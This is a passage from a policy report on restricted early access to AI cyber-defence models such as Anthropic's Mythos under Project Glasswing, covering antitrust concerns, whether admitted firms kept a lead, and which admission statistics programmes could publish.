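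Nobody can run this test on the public lists, because they contain only organisations that were given access. As a partial substitute, an auditor could rank the world's most widely used software suppliers and check which ones had access on a given date. Even that check would be unreliable, because some Glasswing members are unidentified and a supplier that appears to be missing may have joined without announcing it.

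### The competition concern

Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Project Glasswing could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Singh is concerned that partners who share technical data and best practices could start to coordinate their behaviour in the market. They could also gain an unfair lead over excluded rivals. For example, Google could use Mythos to secure its browser before competing browser makers had the chance, and CrowdStrike got a model that smaller security firms did not.

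An illegal group boycott requires an agreement, and Anthropic has described the choice of partners as its own. If the partners had no say, the argument about exclusion is weaker. Competition between developers also limits the harm. Singh noted that Oracle was missing from Glasswing, but OpenAI named Oracle as a participant in its own program nine days after Glasswing's launch.

Singh wants the US Department of Justice to review the arrangement through a business review letter, in which the department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a planned collaboration. The department quickly cleared joint work on medical supplies through this process during the COVID-19 pandemic. A review could limit what partners share and how long they have exclusive access. It could also examine whether partners use the model only for security or also to improve their commercial products.

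Security companies disagree about how much exclusion matters. Liverton Security says criticism of who gets access is legitimate, but considers the Glasswing advantage temporary. Simulint's *Would Palo Alto Exist in a Glasswing World?* warns that concentrated access could harm competition and creativity in the long term, but argues that early access doesn't automatically bring a lasting advantage.

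The developers generally reply that restriction is a stage on the way to wider access. Anthropic said in August that its goal had always been to extend Mythos-level defence to as many defenders as it safely could. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said that "democratizing access to frontier intelligence for defenders is crucial". Neither statement covers what partners share with each other, which Singh had asked about. At launch, Anthropic did promise to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

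### Whether the head start lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Glasswing began. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that some people considered it equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored lower on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in developing working exploits. Mosk gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model released in June. The public version of GPT-5.5 also blocked some of the riskiest work, so excluded firms didn't get all of its abilities.

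The Glasswing firms' lead in disclosures over Chinese firms had not shrunk by September. In Mosk's monthly estimates, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 27% and 68% more vulnerabilities than expected in their first two months of access, and between 62% and 189% more in later months. But the Chinese firms relied mainly on weaker domestic models, and the Glasswing firms were offered a stronger model, Mythos 5, in June. The growing gap therefore doesn't show how long a lead lasts over a competitor that gets a similar model.

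Large firms elsewhere are a more useful comparison for judging competition, and they may have begun to catch up. From June, disclosures by 26 large non-Chinese firms rose by about 34% relative to those of Chinese and Russian firms, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. Some of these firms may have joined Glasswing, and others may have used public models. Companies everywhere may also have been looking harder for bugs, which Epoch AI suggests may explain part of the general rise in serious vulnerabilities.

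More disclosures don't necessarily mean more sales, so none of these figures shows whether admitted firms took customers from their rivals. A regulator could test this by comparing contracts won and lost by similar security vendors with and without access, starting before April 2026. If the admitted vendors' gains disappeared after October, when rivals could apply for Mythos, the head start was temporary. If the gains continued, early access may have helped those vendors win customers who then stayed.

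### Figures a program should publish

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls for independent audits, mandatory publication of aggregate performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. For an audit of admissions, the most useful figures would be:

- applications, approvals, refusals and undecided cases in each tier, by country, size and type of organisation
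- the median wait for a decision, and the wait that the slowest tenth of applicants exceed
- organisations and seats in use at the end of each quarter, with members chosen by the developer separate from those who applied
- the value of credits and discounts given to each group
- the share of approved organisations that were already customers, investors or suppliers
- the number of government objections, and how often the developer followed them
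- estimates of the people protected in each country, with the method used

Developers should publish country, size and type in combination as well as separately. This invented example shows why.

| | American applicants | Approved | Foreign applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 800 | 640 (80%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Small | 200 | 60 (30%) | 150 | 45 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 200 | 85 (43%) |

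American and foreign applicants of the same size are equally likely to be approved, so the higher overall approval rate for Americans is not evidence that reviewers favour them. The gap arises because small organisations are approved less often and make up a larger share of foreign applicants. Relaxing the country rules would not address the low approval rate for small organisations.

Some members have good reasons to stay anonymous. A power company, for example, may not want attackers to know which tools it uses. When the developer publishes membership totals, it can protect these members by merging any group with fewer than five organisations into a larger one, such as a region. An outside auditor could check the totals against the confidential membership list.

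Anthropic already publishes similar figures about its results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities by 22 May. Counting applications should be easier, because every applicant to the CVP fills in a form and gets a decision, and organisations give their legal name and address.
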